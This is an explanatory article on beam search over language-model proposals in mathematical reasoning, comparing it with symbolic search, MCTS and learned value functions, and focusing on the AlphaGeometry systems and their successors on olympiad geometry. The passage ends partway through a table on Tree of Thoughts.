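# Beam search over language-model proposals in reasoning, and how it compares with symbolic search and learned value functions

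## Beam search and the parts of a reasoning search

Beam search builds a solution step by step. It extends several partial solutions side by side, ranks the results after every step, and keeps only a fixed number of the best. Many AI systems that prove theorems or solve mathematics problems combine it with a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. The language model generates possible next steps, such as a line of algebra, a command in a formal proof or a new point in a geometric figure. A numerical score determines which partial solutions the search keeps.

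The main alternatives each change part of this arrangement. Some systems rank partial solutions with a learned value function, a model that estimates how promising each one is. Symbolic systems choose their steps by rules that people wrote, without a language model. The simplest alternative samples many complete solutions independently and selects one, without building a tree. Which approach works best depends on how accurate the score is, how much the proposed steps differ, and how many problems each method solves with the same amount of computation. Researchers have run all four approaches on the same geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students, which allows an unusually direct comparison.

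### States, steps, scores and checkers

Reasoning by search forms a tree. The root is the problem, and every other point is a state, which consists of the problem and the steps taken so far. Each branch adds one step. In the Game of 24, a puzzle often used as a test, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one possible first step is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The next step might be 10 − 4 = 6, and the last 4 × 6 = 24. This tree is only three levels deep, but it has many branches at each level, and most of them don't lead to 24.

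Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, divides a reasoning search system into four parts. A proposal mechanism supplies candidate steps, an evaluation ranks partial solutions, a goal test recognises a finished solution, and a search strategy determines which state to extend next. A language model that supplies the steps is called the proposal model, or the policy in some papers. The evaluation produces the score, and a checker is a program that can carry out the goal test with certainty. Sharon separates the evaluation from the goal test, which earlier descriptions often combined. This matters in practice because a wrong solution can receive a high score but cannot pass a checker.

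These parts vary with the domain. In olympiad geometry, a state is the figure plus whatever the search has added to it, and a step is an auxiliary construction, a point, line or circle that the problem does not mention but that makes a proof possible. The checker is a deduction engine, a program that derives every fact its rules allow from the premises and checks whether the desired conclusion is among those facts. In formal proof, the usual checker is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify a whole proof, and a step is a tactic, a command that transforms what remains to be proved. In written mathematics, a step is a line or paragraph of prose. A program can often compare the final answer with a known one, but it can't certify the prose leading to it.

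Some programs can also rule out a partial solution early. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Hariri, Chen and colleagues call a test on a partial solution sound for rejection if failing it guarantees that no continuation can succeed. In symbols, H(z) = 0 implies U(y) = 0 for every complete solution y that begins with z, where H is the test and U is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. In the Game of 24, for example, a test can reject any partial solution that divides by zero. A search loses no correct solutions by discarding those that fail a sound test. Discarding a partial solution for a low learned score is riskier, because learned scores generally lack this guarantee.

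### The algorithm, with an example

Let K be the beam width, the number of partial solutions the search keeps at each level. Let b be the number of candidate steps the proposal model generates for each state, and let D be the maximum depth of the search, in levels.

1. Start with a beam that contains only the problem.
2. For each state in the beam, get b possible next steps from the proposal model, and append each of them to the state. This gives at most K × b new states.
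3. If there is a checker, run it on the new states, and stop if one of them is a complete and valid solution.
4. Compute a score for each new state.
5. Keep the K states with the highest scores and discard the rest.
6. Repeat from 2 until the search reaches depth D. If there is no checker, return the complete solution with the highest score.

Without a checker, a solution that finishes early stays in the beam unextended and competes with the others on its score.

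Beam search examines far fewer states than an exhaustive search. With ten proposals per state and a depth of five, the whole tree below the root has 111,110 states. A beam of width 4 examines ten states on the first level and at most 40 on each of the other four, for a maximum of 170. But stage 5 is irreversible. As Hariri and colleagues point out, no later computation can recover a solution once the search has discarded its beginning. The search can therefore find a particular solution only if every partial version of it, from the first step onwards, ranks among the K best on its level. Hariri and colleagues add that the order of the competing states often matters more here than the absolute accuracy of their scores, since scores that are all too high by the same amount do no harm.

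Suppose the proposal model offers three first steps, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the score is this probability. Only C leads to a solution, through a second step that the model gives probability 0.5. A beam of width 2 keeps A and B and permanently discards C, so it fails however deep it searches. A beam of width 3 also keeps C, and the checker accepts the solution when the model proposes the right second step.

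Running the checker before ranking the candidates helps. Suppose each of the three first steps has two continuations, each with probability 0.5. The two-step paths then have probability 0.25 each if they start with A, 0.15 if they start with B, and 0.10 if they start with C. The solution starts with C, so it is tied for last among the six paths, and a width-3 beam that ranked before checking would discard it.

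If we sample independently from the same tree, a single complete sample is the solution with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Twenty samples include it at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^20, about 0.88, and it takes 29 samples to pass 0.95. Each further sample raises the chance of success a little, whereas the beam always fails at width 2 and always succeeds at width 3. How much compute each method uses depends on how many calls it makes to the model.

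### Other ways to search the same tree

Beam search belongs to a family of methods that differ mainly in what they remember.

| Method | What it keeps | What it discards | Can it go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | One partial solution | Every step except the top-ranked one | No |
| Best-of-N | N complete solutions | Nothing until all are complete, then all but one | No, but every sample starts again from the problem |
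| Beam search | K partial solutions per level | Everything ranked below them | No |
| Best-first search | Every state not yet extended | Nothing | Yes, to any waiting state |
| A* | Every state not yet extended, with its cost so far | Nothing | Yes, to any waiting state |
| Monte Carlo tree search | The tree so far, with visit counts and average results | Nothing | Yes, on every new walk from the root |

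Greedy decoding is beam search with a width of one. In the example it takes A and fails.

Best-of-N uses the sampling method already described, then applies a rule to select one of the N results. With a checker, the selection is trivial. Without one, the method has to use a score to find a correct solution, and only about two of the 20 samples in the example would be correct. Another common rule is voting, which returns the most frequent final answer.

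Best-first search puts all waiting states in a single queue, whatever their level, and always extends the one with the highest score. In the example, it extends A, then B, then looks at the two continuations of A (0.25 each), and then reaches C, because 0.2 is now the highest probability left. A low rank only delays C. The queue can grow very large, so the search can use a lot of memory.

A* (pronounced "A star") is a best-first search that extends the state with the lowest value of f = g + h, where g is the cost of the path so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. The estimate is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost, and with an admissible estimate the first solution that A* takes from the queue is the cheapest. Sharon notes that neither g nor h has a natural definition in language-model reasoning, and that many systems replace h with a likelihood of success,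 which is better when it is higher. Taking the negative logarithm of a probability turns it into a cost, which is better when it is lower. In the example, C has g = −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61. A perfect estimate would give C h = −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, for a total of 2.30, and would give A and B an infinite remaining cost, so A* would extend C first. In practice, nobody has a perfect estimate, and an estimate from a language model is rarely admissible.

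One program can run most of these methods. *Best-First Beam Search* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) presents a general algorithm with four settings: the order of the queue, the stopping rule, the number of partial solutions allowed at each length, and the estimate h. Putting shorter partial solutions first, with no limit on their number, gives breadth-first search, which completes each level of the tree before the next. Adding a limit of K at each length turns this into beam search, while ordering by score with no limit gives best-first search or A*. Because a text's log-probability can only fall as the text grows, a search can combine best-first order with the limit of K and still return the same result as ordinary beam search. In machine translation, this was about 30% faster than ordinary beam search, and about ten times faster when K was 500.

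Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) learns about the tree by trying it out. It repeatedly walks down from the root, adds a new state where the known tree ends, evaluates that state (often by letting the model finish the solution from there), and passes the result back up to every state on the path. A common rule for choosing a step a at a state z takes the step with the highest value of

Q(z, a) + c · √(ln n(z) / n(z, a)).

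Q is the average result of the walks that took this step, n(z) is the number of visits to the state, n(z, a) is the number of times the search has taken the step, and c is a constant. The second term is large for steps with few visits, so the search eventually returns to a neglected branch. The search takes untried steps first, so in the example one of the first three walks goes through C, and that walk finds the solution half the time. If it fails, A, B and C have the same average result and number of visits, and the search soon tries C again.

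Researchers disagree about when to use MCTS. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, consider it well suited to reasoning where evaluations are noisy, sparse, or available only for finished solutions, and think beam search and A* can save effort when a reliable estimate is available. Sharon also favors MCTS because a language model may suggest different steps each time it sees the same state, and MCTS can return to that state and sample again. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, are less convinced that its randomness helps once a system has a value function. They argue that random exploration serves mostly to learn that function, and that the system should then exploit it. Their substitute, lookahead search, is a beam search that generates up to k further steps from each candidate, scores the end point, and ranks the candidate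 by that score. With k = 0 it is ordinary beam search.

### From words to whole steps

Beam search comes from speech recognition. In 1971 a group of scientists in the United States recommended a five-year programme to build a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Dragon, an early attempt at Carnegie Mellon University, followed every possible path through a network of permitted sentences, and was slow. Its successor, Harpy, described in Bruce Lowerre's doctoral thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), followed only a few of the best paths in parallel. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy calls the surviving paths "a beam of near-miss alternatives around the best path", and stresses that this method contained the exponential growth of the search without backtracking. On a task with 1,011 words, Harpy had a semantic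 error of 5%, half of what the programme allowed.

Beam search later became standard for neural networks that produce text, through its use in machine translation. Each level of the tree adds one token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The search extends each partial sentence with every token in the vocabulary and ranks the results by probability. Exhaustive search is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of length 20. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) report in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* that beam search improved on greedy decoding in many text-generation tasks, although very wide beams can make translations worse. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Tokens* that it does well in translation and summarization, where output length is fairly predictable, and less well in dialogue and stories.

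Reasoning systems mostly apply beam search to whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. Each level of the tree adds one step, which may be dozens of tokens long, and the search ranks candidates only when the step is complete. A token-level method, usually random sampling, still generates each step. A token-level search can consider every possible next token, but the number of possible steps grows exponentially with their length, so the proposal model can supply only a small selection. The search may therefore miss a solution because the model never proposed the right step, and a wider beam does not necessarily fix this. The selection is also usually random, so a second run may explore a different tree.

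A system can obtain the selection by sampling b steps independently, adding a penalty for similarity, or asking the model to list b different options in one reply. Sharon warns that such lists often vary less than independent samples, and near-duplicates are a problem for beams in general.

Step size is also a design choice. According to Wei and colleagues, small steps allow scores to guide the search more often but make the tree larger and require more computation, while large steps give a smaller tree and coarser feedback. With the largest steps, each state is a complete solution and each branch is a rewrite of it.

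Snell and colleagues describe a typical search for written mathematics. It samples N first steps, scores them, keeps the best N/M, and samples M continuations of each, giving N candidates again. With N = 16 and M = 4, it keeps four partial solutions and samples four continuations of each. (They call M the "beam width", but as the term is used above, the width is N/M. Both are 4 in this example.) The search continues until the solutions are complete or it has run for 40 rounds. It then adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

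### Three kinds of score

Beam search works with any score, and the choice among them changes what the search looks for. Three are common.

The cheapest is the proposal model's own log-probability. For a partial solution made of tokens z₁, z₂, …, z_t, it is the sum

log p(z₁) + log p(z₂ | z₁) + … + log p(z_t | z₁, …, z_{t−1}),

where each term also depends on the problem. The model computes these numbers anyway as it writes. Since every term is zero or negative, long solutions score lower than short ones, and many systems divide by the length to compensate. The sum measures how likely the model is to write something. Whether it is correct, or useful, is a different question, and in the example the most probable first step is a dead end.

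A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. It is trained on examples with a label on each step to predict whether a step is correct, given the problem and the earlier steps. The search needs one score for the whole partial solution, and there is no agreed way to get it from the step scores. Some systems multiply them, some add them, and Snell and colleagues got their best results using only the last step's score.

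A value function estimates how promising a state is, usually as the probability that the proposal model will reach a correct solution from there, though it may also estimate the number of steps remaining. The exact value is an average over all the ways the model might continue, so it depends on the model as well as the state. A state from which a weak model almost never succeeds may have a high value for a strong one. Hariri and colleagues observe that this average is the ideal score for a search that commits to one partial solution and returns a single completion of it. It only approximates the ideal score for a search that collects several solutions and then chooses among them, because how much another solution helps depends on those already found.

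Suppose that in the example A, B and C are all true statements, but only C is useful. Log-probability ranks A first. A perfect PRM rates all three as correct, so its scores don't distinguish them. A perfect value function gives A and B a value of 0 and C a value of 0.5, which is the chance that the model goes on to write the right second step. With that score, even a beam of width 1 finds the solution. A system without a trained value function can estimate the same values by having the model finish the solution several times from each state and measuring how often it succeeds. This estimate is noisy. With four attempts from C, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four fail.

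In practice, the way researchers obtain labels blurs the distinction between a PRM and a value function. Paying people to mark every step is expensive, so many teams have a model finish the solution several times from each step and label the step by the results. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight completions per step. They tested labelling a step as correct if any completion reached the right answer, and labelling it with the fraction that did. They point out that this measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that step, which is what a value function estimates. The label may not show whether the step itself is correct, because a model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one.

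In their tests on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution, a PRM trained on 860,000 samples with labels derived from completions had an average F1 score of 40.1 (F1 balances two kinds of accuracy). A PRM trained on 264,000 samples with human labels reached 56.5. The two were nearly level at selecting the best of eight complete solutions, with average accuracies of 65.9% and 64.9%. The term PRM therefore doesn't specify which quantity a search is using. Snell and colleagues also trained their PRM on completions, and they describe its outputs as value estimates.

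## The case for beam search with an exact checker

On one view, a reasoning system needs only two strong parts, a proposal model trained for the task and a checker that never accepts a wrong solution. A plain beam search can connect them, using the model's log-probability as the score. The evidence comes mainly from geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program built this way. It solved 25 of the 30 olympiad problems in the IMO-AG-30 test set, compared with ten for the best earlier program, though one of the 25 proofs is disputed.

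If an exact checker tests every candidate, a useless step wastes some computing time but can't produce a false proof. The proposal model can therefore be wrong most of the time, as long as it is occasionally right. The score only has to keep the beginning of a solution in the beam, because the checker determines whether a candidate is a solution.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason for using a symbolic checker. A long geometry proof needs many exact algebraic manipulations, and the paper argues that language models are too unreliable to verify them. That argument is less convincing now, since *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad in ordinary language. A symbolic checker still offers a guarantee that a language model doesn't,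 and it's fast enough to test thousands of candidates.

### How AlphaGeometry searches

Any figure allows infinitely many auxiliary constructions, such as midpoints and reflections. AlphaGeometry uses a language model to choose among them and a symbolic engine to do all the deduction.

1. The engine runs on the original figure. If it reaches the desired conclusion, the search ends.
2. Otherwise, the language model reads the problem and any earlier constructions, and proposes new points, each in a separate copy of the figure.
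3. The engine runs again on each extended figure.
4. If none of them yields the conclusion, the beam keeps the figures with the highest scores, and the model proposes a further point for each.

A simple illustration is proving that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC. The engine fails at first, and the model then proposes D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides (AB = AC, BD = DC, and AD in common), so angles ABD and ACD are equal. Since B, D and C lie on one line, these are the angles at B and C.

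For the olympiad problems, Trinh and colleagues used a beam width of 512, 32 proposals per state and a maximum depth of 16, which allows up to 230,432 constructions per problem. They ran the language model on four graphics processors per problem and the engine on a pool of 10,000 ordinary processors shared by all 30 problems.

The score has little effect at these settings. The first level has 32 candidates, so a beam of 512 keeps them all. The second has 1,024, and the engine tests every one before the search discards any. The ranking of partial solutions therefore can't affect whether the search solves a problem that needs at most two constructions. When Trinh and colleagues limited the depth to two, AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems, which suggests that the ranking mattered for only about four of the 25.

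### The deduction engine

The engine has a rule-based half and an algebraic half. The rule-based half is a deductive database (DD). It stores known facts and applies rules of the form

Q ← P₁, …, P_k,

which means that if P₁ to P_k all hold, so does Q. The facts are statements about points, for example that three of them are collinear or that two segments are equal. Rules like these can capture many standard theorems, but they cope badly with long chains of arithmetic, such as adding and subtracting a series of angles.

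The algebraic half (AR) turns such chains into linear equations. Let s(AB) be the angle between line AB and the horizontal, ignoring multiples of 180°. The equality ∠ABC = ∠XYZ then becomes

s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ).

Ratios become linear when AR takes logarithms, so AB : CD = EF : GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. Each equation fills one row of a matrix. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, then brings out what follows from them. Suppose the known equations are

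a − b = b − c, d − c = a − d and b − c = c − e.

Elimination expresses the first three quantities in terms of the last two: a = 1.5d − 0.5e, b = d and c = 0.5d + 0.5e. The engine has now derived b = d, which is not one of the original equations.

DD and AR take turns. If DD proves that AB is parallel to CD, AR adds the equation s(AB) = s(CD), repeats the elimination, and passes any new equalities back to DD. This continues until neither can add anything, usually within seconds and at most a few minutes. The resulting facts are called the deduction closure. AlphaGeometry2's developers call the whole engine DDAR.

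The engine can also trace any fact back to the premises it depends on, which lets it remove unnecessary steps from a proof. For the first problem of the 2004 Olympiad, the trace showed that the proof didn't need one premise of the translated problem, so AlphaGeometry had proved a more general theorem.

The engine's proofs are valid, but its failure to find one doesn't show that a construction was useless. The proof may need a theorem that the engine's rules don't cover. The search can then discard a construction that a stronger engine would have turned into a proof.

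### Training on synthetic proofs

Very few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a program can read, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. Their program sampled nearly a billion random figures, building each figure one construction at a time, which prevents contradictory premises. The engine then derived every fact it could from each figure. For each fact, it traced back a proof and a minimal set of premises. The premises and the fact form a problem, and the proof is its solution.

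The auxiliary points come from premises in P that the proof uses but that aren't needed to draw the objects N mentions. Trinh and colleagues call these premises the dependency difference and move them from the problem to the proof. In one of their examples, N is the fact that HA is perpendicular to BC. The proof also uses points D and E, which aren't needed to draw HA or BC, so the training example leaves them out of the problem and constructs them in the proof. By training on such texts, the model learns to add points that a problem doesn't mention.

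Some of these points may be unnecessary, so the program tries removing each subset of them and reruns the engine to check whether it still finds a proof.

The process took 72 hours on 100,000 processors and produced about 500 million proofs. Removing duplicates left 100 million, of which 9 million had at least one auxiliary construction. None of the 30 test problems was among them. Trinh and colleagues trained a small language model, with 151 million parameters, first on all 100 million proofs and then on the 9 million with auxiliary constructions.

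This training helps explain why log-probability can serve as a score. AlphaGeometry's model learned from constructions that proofs needed, so the probability it gives a new point is closer to an estimate of how useful the point will be. That probability still isn't a value function, because the model wasn't trained on failed searches or trained to estimate how close a figure is to a proof.

### What each part contributes

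To separate the contributions of the engine and the model, Trinh and colleagues kept the engine fixed and changed the source of the constructions.

| Source of auxiliary constructions | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| None (engine alone) | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 |
| Human-designed heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's language model | 25 |

The engine alone solves more than half of the problems the full system solves. Much of its strength comes from the algebra, since DD without AR solves only seven. Adding the trained model solves 11 more.

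GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model, adds just one solved problem, even with detailed instructions and examples of the engine's language. It solved none when it wrote complete proofs in prose. The 18 human-designed heuristics do better. Each recognises a pattern in the figure and adds a point. For example, if OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, one rule extends AO beyond O by the same length. This version ran on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computing budget, so AlphaGeometry's seven-problem lead isn't due to more computing.

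The gap is narrower on easier problems. AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% of 231 problems from textbooks, regional contests and famous theorems, while the heuristics solved 92.2%.

Training on the engine's routine deductions also mattered. A model trained only on the proofs with auxiliary constructions solved 21 problems, and one trained without the final stage solved 23. Trinh and colleagues point out that whether a construction is good depends on the engine that uses it. A point that helps a person who knows projective geometry may be useless to a program that only compares angles and ratios. By learning to predict the engine's deductions, the model presumably learns what the engine can do with a new point.

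All these results concern problems that AlphaGeometry's language can state. The test set therefore excludes about a quarter of the Olympiad's non-combinatorial geometry problems, including those about inequalities. People translated the problems by hand. The engine's guarantee covers the translated statement, so an error in translation could lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

### AlphaGeometry2

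AlphaGeometry2 keeps the loop of proposal and deduction but changes nearly everything else. Its language covers sums of angles and moving points, which raises the share of Olympiad geometry problems it can state from 66% to 88%. The new engine is also more than 300 times faster, averaging 3.4 seconds instead of about 1,180 on 25 problems that deduction alone could not solve.

The engine can also handle two points with different names and the same position. To show that X, the intersection of lines a and b, lies on a circle, the model can construct a second point, X′, where a meets the circle. If the engine proves that X′ also lies on b, then X and X′ are the same point, so X is on the circle. Chervonyi and colleagues regard this technique as crucial for hard problems, because it's often easier to prove something about X′ than about X.

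They generated about 300 million theorems for training, from figures up to twice as large as before. Half the proofs contain auxiliary constructions, compared with 9% for the first system. The new model also receives more information. AlphaGeometry's model saw only the problem and the constructions so far. AlphaGeometry2's also gets three sets of facts:

- S₁, the facts that the engine can derive from the premises.
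- S₂, the facts that it can derive if it also assumes the conclusion.
- S₃, the facts that hold numerically in the diagram.

Each set contains the one before it. A fact in S₂ but not S₁ would follow if the conclusion were already known, so it may be a useful intermediate target. A fact in S₃ but not S₂ appears to be true, but the engine cannot derive it even when given the conclusion.

The largest change to the search is running several beams in parallel. One type of beam adds a single point at a time, as before, and another lets the model add several at once. A third forces the model to try different kinds of construction, such as points on a circle or on a perpendicular, equally often. Some beams are narrow and deep (for example, width 64 and depth 10) and others are wide and shallow (width 512 and depth 4). Different language models, some of different sizes, supply the proposals.

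The beams share a database of proved facts. When an attempt fails, the system saves the facts it proved about the original figure but not those about the added point. If one beam uses a new point to prove that two of the original lines are parallel, every other beam can use that fact without constructing the point. Ordinary beam search would lose this work when it discarded the state.

AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50, which covers all the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, with some split in two. The average gold medallist would solve 40.9. With a single beam of the original kind, AlphaGeometry2 solved 38. The first AlphaGeometry solved 27, and the new engine alone solved 16. The parallel beams and the mixture of models account for four of the problems gained over the first AlphaGeometry, and the other improvements account for 11.

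Part of that gain of 11 comes from the wider language. The first system could express only about 33 of the 50 problems, so at least five of the 38 were ones it couldn't attempt. IMO-AG-30 is a fairer comparison because both systems can express all of its problems. On that set, the score rises from 25 to 28 with a single beam and to 30 with the full system. These figures suggest that a plain beam is enough for most of the improvement, but the more elaborate search still added two problems, nearly as many as the three added by all the other changes combined.

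AlphaGeometry2 failed to solve eight problems, six of which could not be expressed in its formal language. The other two are usually solved with advanced techniques that its engine lacks, such as inversion. Chervonyi and colleagues note that a proof without these techniques may exist, but would need more auxiliary points and a longer search. On another 30 hard problems that experts had proposed for the Olympiad but that were never used, the full system solved 20.

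### A problem from the 2024 Olympiad

The fourth problem of the 2024 Olympiad shows how much one construction can do. Triangle ABC has AB < AC < BC, and I is the centre of its inscribed circle. X is the point on BC, other than C, for which the line through X parallel to AC touches that circle. Similarly, Y is the point on BC, other than B, for which the line through Y parallel to AB touches it. Line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The problem is to prove that

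∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

Angle KIL is awkward because it combines two midpoints with the centre of the inscribed circle, and it doesn't follow directly from the angles of ABC. Human contestants typically turn to trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry2 added one point, E, on line BI such that ∠AEB = 90°, after which the proof needs only angles and ratios.

1. Triangles ABE and YBI are similar. Each has half of angle B at the vertex B, and they have right angles at E and I.
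2. Triangles ALE and IPC are similar. Both are isosceles, and the angles at L and P both equal angle B.
3. By comparing ratios of sides, the engine can show that triangle ALI is similar to CPX and that AKI is similar to BPY.
4. It follows that ∠AIL = ∠CXP and ∠AIK = ∠BYP. The two angles at I add up to ∠KIL. Those at X and Y are two of the angles of triangle PXY, whose third angle is ∠YPX, so the sum is 180°.

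The third stage is a typical task for the algebraic half of the engine. The first of its two similarities can be derived from Stage 2, which gives AL/CP = AE/IC. Triangles AEI and CIX are also similar, since each has a right angle and an angle equal to half of angle C, so AE/IC = AI/CX. Together, these equations give AL/CP = AI/CX, a step that takes a single addition when the ratios are written as logarithms. Angles LAI and PCX both equal half of angle A, so triangles ALI and CPX are similar.

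AlphaGeometry2 found its proof within 30 seconds, and the chair of the Olympiad's problem selection committee gave it full marks. The proof depended on the model proposing a single construction, E, so the search did not need to rank partial solutions.

### How much the proposal model matters

Chervonyi and colleagues also tested a model at different stages of training, using a plain beam. The engine alone solves 16 of the 50 problems. With the model, it solved 27 after only 250 training steps, or about 200 million tokens, and eventually reached 38. The first 250 steps therefore produced half of the 22-problem gain, and the other half took far more training.

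A mediocre proposal model can be enough when the checker is exact. Many problems probably need only an ordinary construction, and the checker filters out the useless ones. But the harder half of the gain came from better proposals, so the model's quality still matters.

The model also needs the right kind of training. In *Euclid-Omni*, Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) reused AlphaGeometry's basic design with a new engine that solves 16 of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 by itself. Adding proposals from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, two general-purpose models, raised this to 17. Their own seven-billion-parameter model, trained on 100,000 synthetic problems, raised it to 22, with a beam width of 128, a depth of 4 and log-probability as the score. In their comparison, AlphaGeometry solved 21 when trained on 20 million problems and 25 when trained on 100 million.

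The impressive saving in training data isn't a pure test of data quality, because Li and colleagues started from a model that had already learned a good deal of mathematics and was more than 40 times the size of AlphaGeometry's. Still, in both experiments, specialised training led to several more solved problems than general ability alone.

Other features of the model made little difference in AlphaGeometry2. A specialised vocabulary was no better than a general one, and proofs in English worked as well as proofs in the formal language. Prior training on mathematics didn't raise the score, and a model with 3.3 billion parameters did no better than smaller ones. But these models proposed slightly different points, and the full system solved more problems by combining them. A model that took the diagram as input brought no improvement by itself, but it helped as part of the group. *GenesisGeo*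 (2025) makes a stronger case for diagrams, on the grounds that people rely on visual cues when they choose constructions. It introduces a dataset of a million problems that pairs diagrams with text and machine-checkable proofs.

Good results may not require a language model. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that randomly chosen points also solve 25 of the 30 problems, which supports the case for symbolic methods.

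### What later systems kept

ByteDance's Seed-Geometry, described in *Seed-Prover*, follows AlphaGeometry's design closely. An engine derives all the facts it can, a language model proposes one construction at a time, and beam search ranks the results by their total log-probability. The developers generated 230 million training problems and rewrote an earlier Python engine in C++, which made it about 100 times faster. They also added single commands to the geometry language for some constructions that would otherwise take many steps.

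They tried and rejected two alternatives to the plain beam. One was a value function that estimated the number of steps remaining, but its errors made the results of extensive searches worse. The other was to generate the whole sequence of constructions at once, which did much worse than adding them one by one. AlphaGeometry2's developers found that beams that could add several points at once reached solutions faster, but that the model often needed information about the effect of its first points before it could propose the rest.

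Seed-Geometry's model proposes constructions that suit the figure in general, without being given the statement to be proved. The engine then checks whether any of them leads to a proof. The developers found that this simplified both training and solving. This design is an extreme version of the idea that an exact checker can make up for a less informed proposal model.

Seed-Geometry solved 43 problems in IMO-AG-50, including three that AlphaGeometry2 missed, but it missed two that AlphaGeometry2 solved. A difference of one problem hardly shows which system is better. However, AlphaGeometry2 uses several cooperating beams and Seed-Geometry uses a single search design, so their similar results are good evidence that a plain beam can be enough. On 39 harder problems proposed for the Olympiad, *Seed-Prover* reports 22 solutions for Seed-Geometry and 19 for AlphaGeometry2, which hadn't attempted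 all of them. After people had translated the geometry problem from the 2025 Olympiad, Seed-Geometry solved it in two seconds.

One qualification is that ByteDance used statistics from more than 20 years of competitions to guide the generation of its training problems, whereas both versions of AlphaGeometry started from random figures. Chervonyi and colleagues chose random figures partly to rule out leakage from existing problems. An earlier system, TongGeometry, also provides evidence for value functions, as it solved 28 problems in IMO-AG-30 without one and 30 with one.

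Other developers have concentrated on the engine. *Aristotle* (2025) describes Yuclid, an engine that extends AlphaGeometry's algebra to squared lengths. This lets it use a general form of Pythagoras's theorem, in which AB is perpendicular to CD exactly when

AC² + BD² = AD² + BC².

The developers also looked through their generated data for small problems that needed auxiliary constructions and turned several of them into new rules, so the engine can solve such cases without a proposal. But stronger engines can be slower. Adding the law of sines let Yuclid prove one more problem in IMO-AG-30 by deduction alone and cut its speed to about a tenth, so the developers leave the rule off by default. In a search that tests thousands of constructions, the slowdown could easily lose more problems than the rule gains.

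The clearest break with this design is InternGeometry, which keeps the engine but drops the beam. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) presented it in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*. InternGeometry is a language model that works with the engine for up to 200 turns. At each turn, it reasons in ordinary language, then either adds a construction or has the engine try to prove an intermediate statement. It uses the result and a compressed record of earlier turns to choose what to try next.

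| System | Training examples | Search | Solved, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 100 million | One beam | 27 |
| AlphaGeometry2, original search | 300 million | One beam | 38 |
| AlphaGeometry2, full system | 300 million | Several beams with shared facts | 42 |
| Seed-Geometry | 230 million | One beam | 43 |
| InternGeometry | 13,000 | Up to 256 attempts of 200 turns | 44 |

InternGeometry's result shows that an exact checker can also be used without a beam. When Zhao and colleagues allowed InternGeometry only to add constructions, its score fell from 44 to 35. This suggests that testing intermediate ideas, which a beam over constructions doesn't allow, is valuable, at least for a model trained to do it. However, the score of 44 doesn't isolate the effect of the new search, because the team also added theorems to the engine and improved its handling of complicated figures.

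It is also unclear whether the method uses little compute. Zhao and colleagues describe its search budget as far smaller than AlphaGeometry2's, but 256 attempts of 200 turns allow 51,200 calls to a large model, each with its own written reasoning. AlphaGeometry2's best single beam, with a width of 128, a depth of 4 and 32 samples per state, tests at most 9,248 constructions.

AlphaGeometry2, Seed-Geometry and InternGeometry all fail on the same five problems. AlphaGeometry2's language can't express any of the five, and Zhao and colleagues attribute most of their system's failures to calculations the engine can't express. A better proposal model or a wider beam wouldn't help with these problems until someone extends the checker.

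## The case for beam search over written reasoning steps

People write most mathematics in ordinary language, and no program can certify an unfinished argument in prose. Supporters of beam search argue that a model trained to score each step can do the checking instead. The search can then drop a solution soon after its first mistake, which saves computing time and keeps the mistake out of the final answer.

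Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.95, and one mistake ruins the solution. A 20-step solution is then correct with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. If beam search generates several candidates for each step, and the judge's choice among them is right with probability 0.99, this probability rises to about 0.82. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected. Recent reasoning models, which write long drafts before they answer, often correct their own mistakes, so they may gain less from beam search.

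### A model that judges its own steps

The simplest judge is the proposal model itself with a different prompt. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 both to propose steps and to evaluate them. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 listed possible operations for each state, then labelled each new state "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", depending on whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. It was prompted to try a few quick combinations and to rule out numbers that were obviously too small or too large. It labelled every state three times to reduce noise, and the search kept the five best states at each level.

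| Method | Success on 100 fairly hard games |
|---|---|
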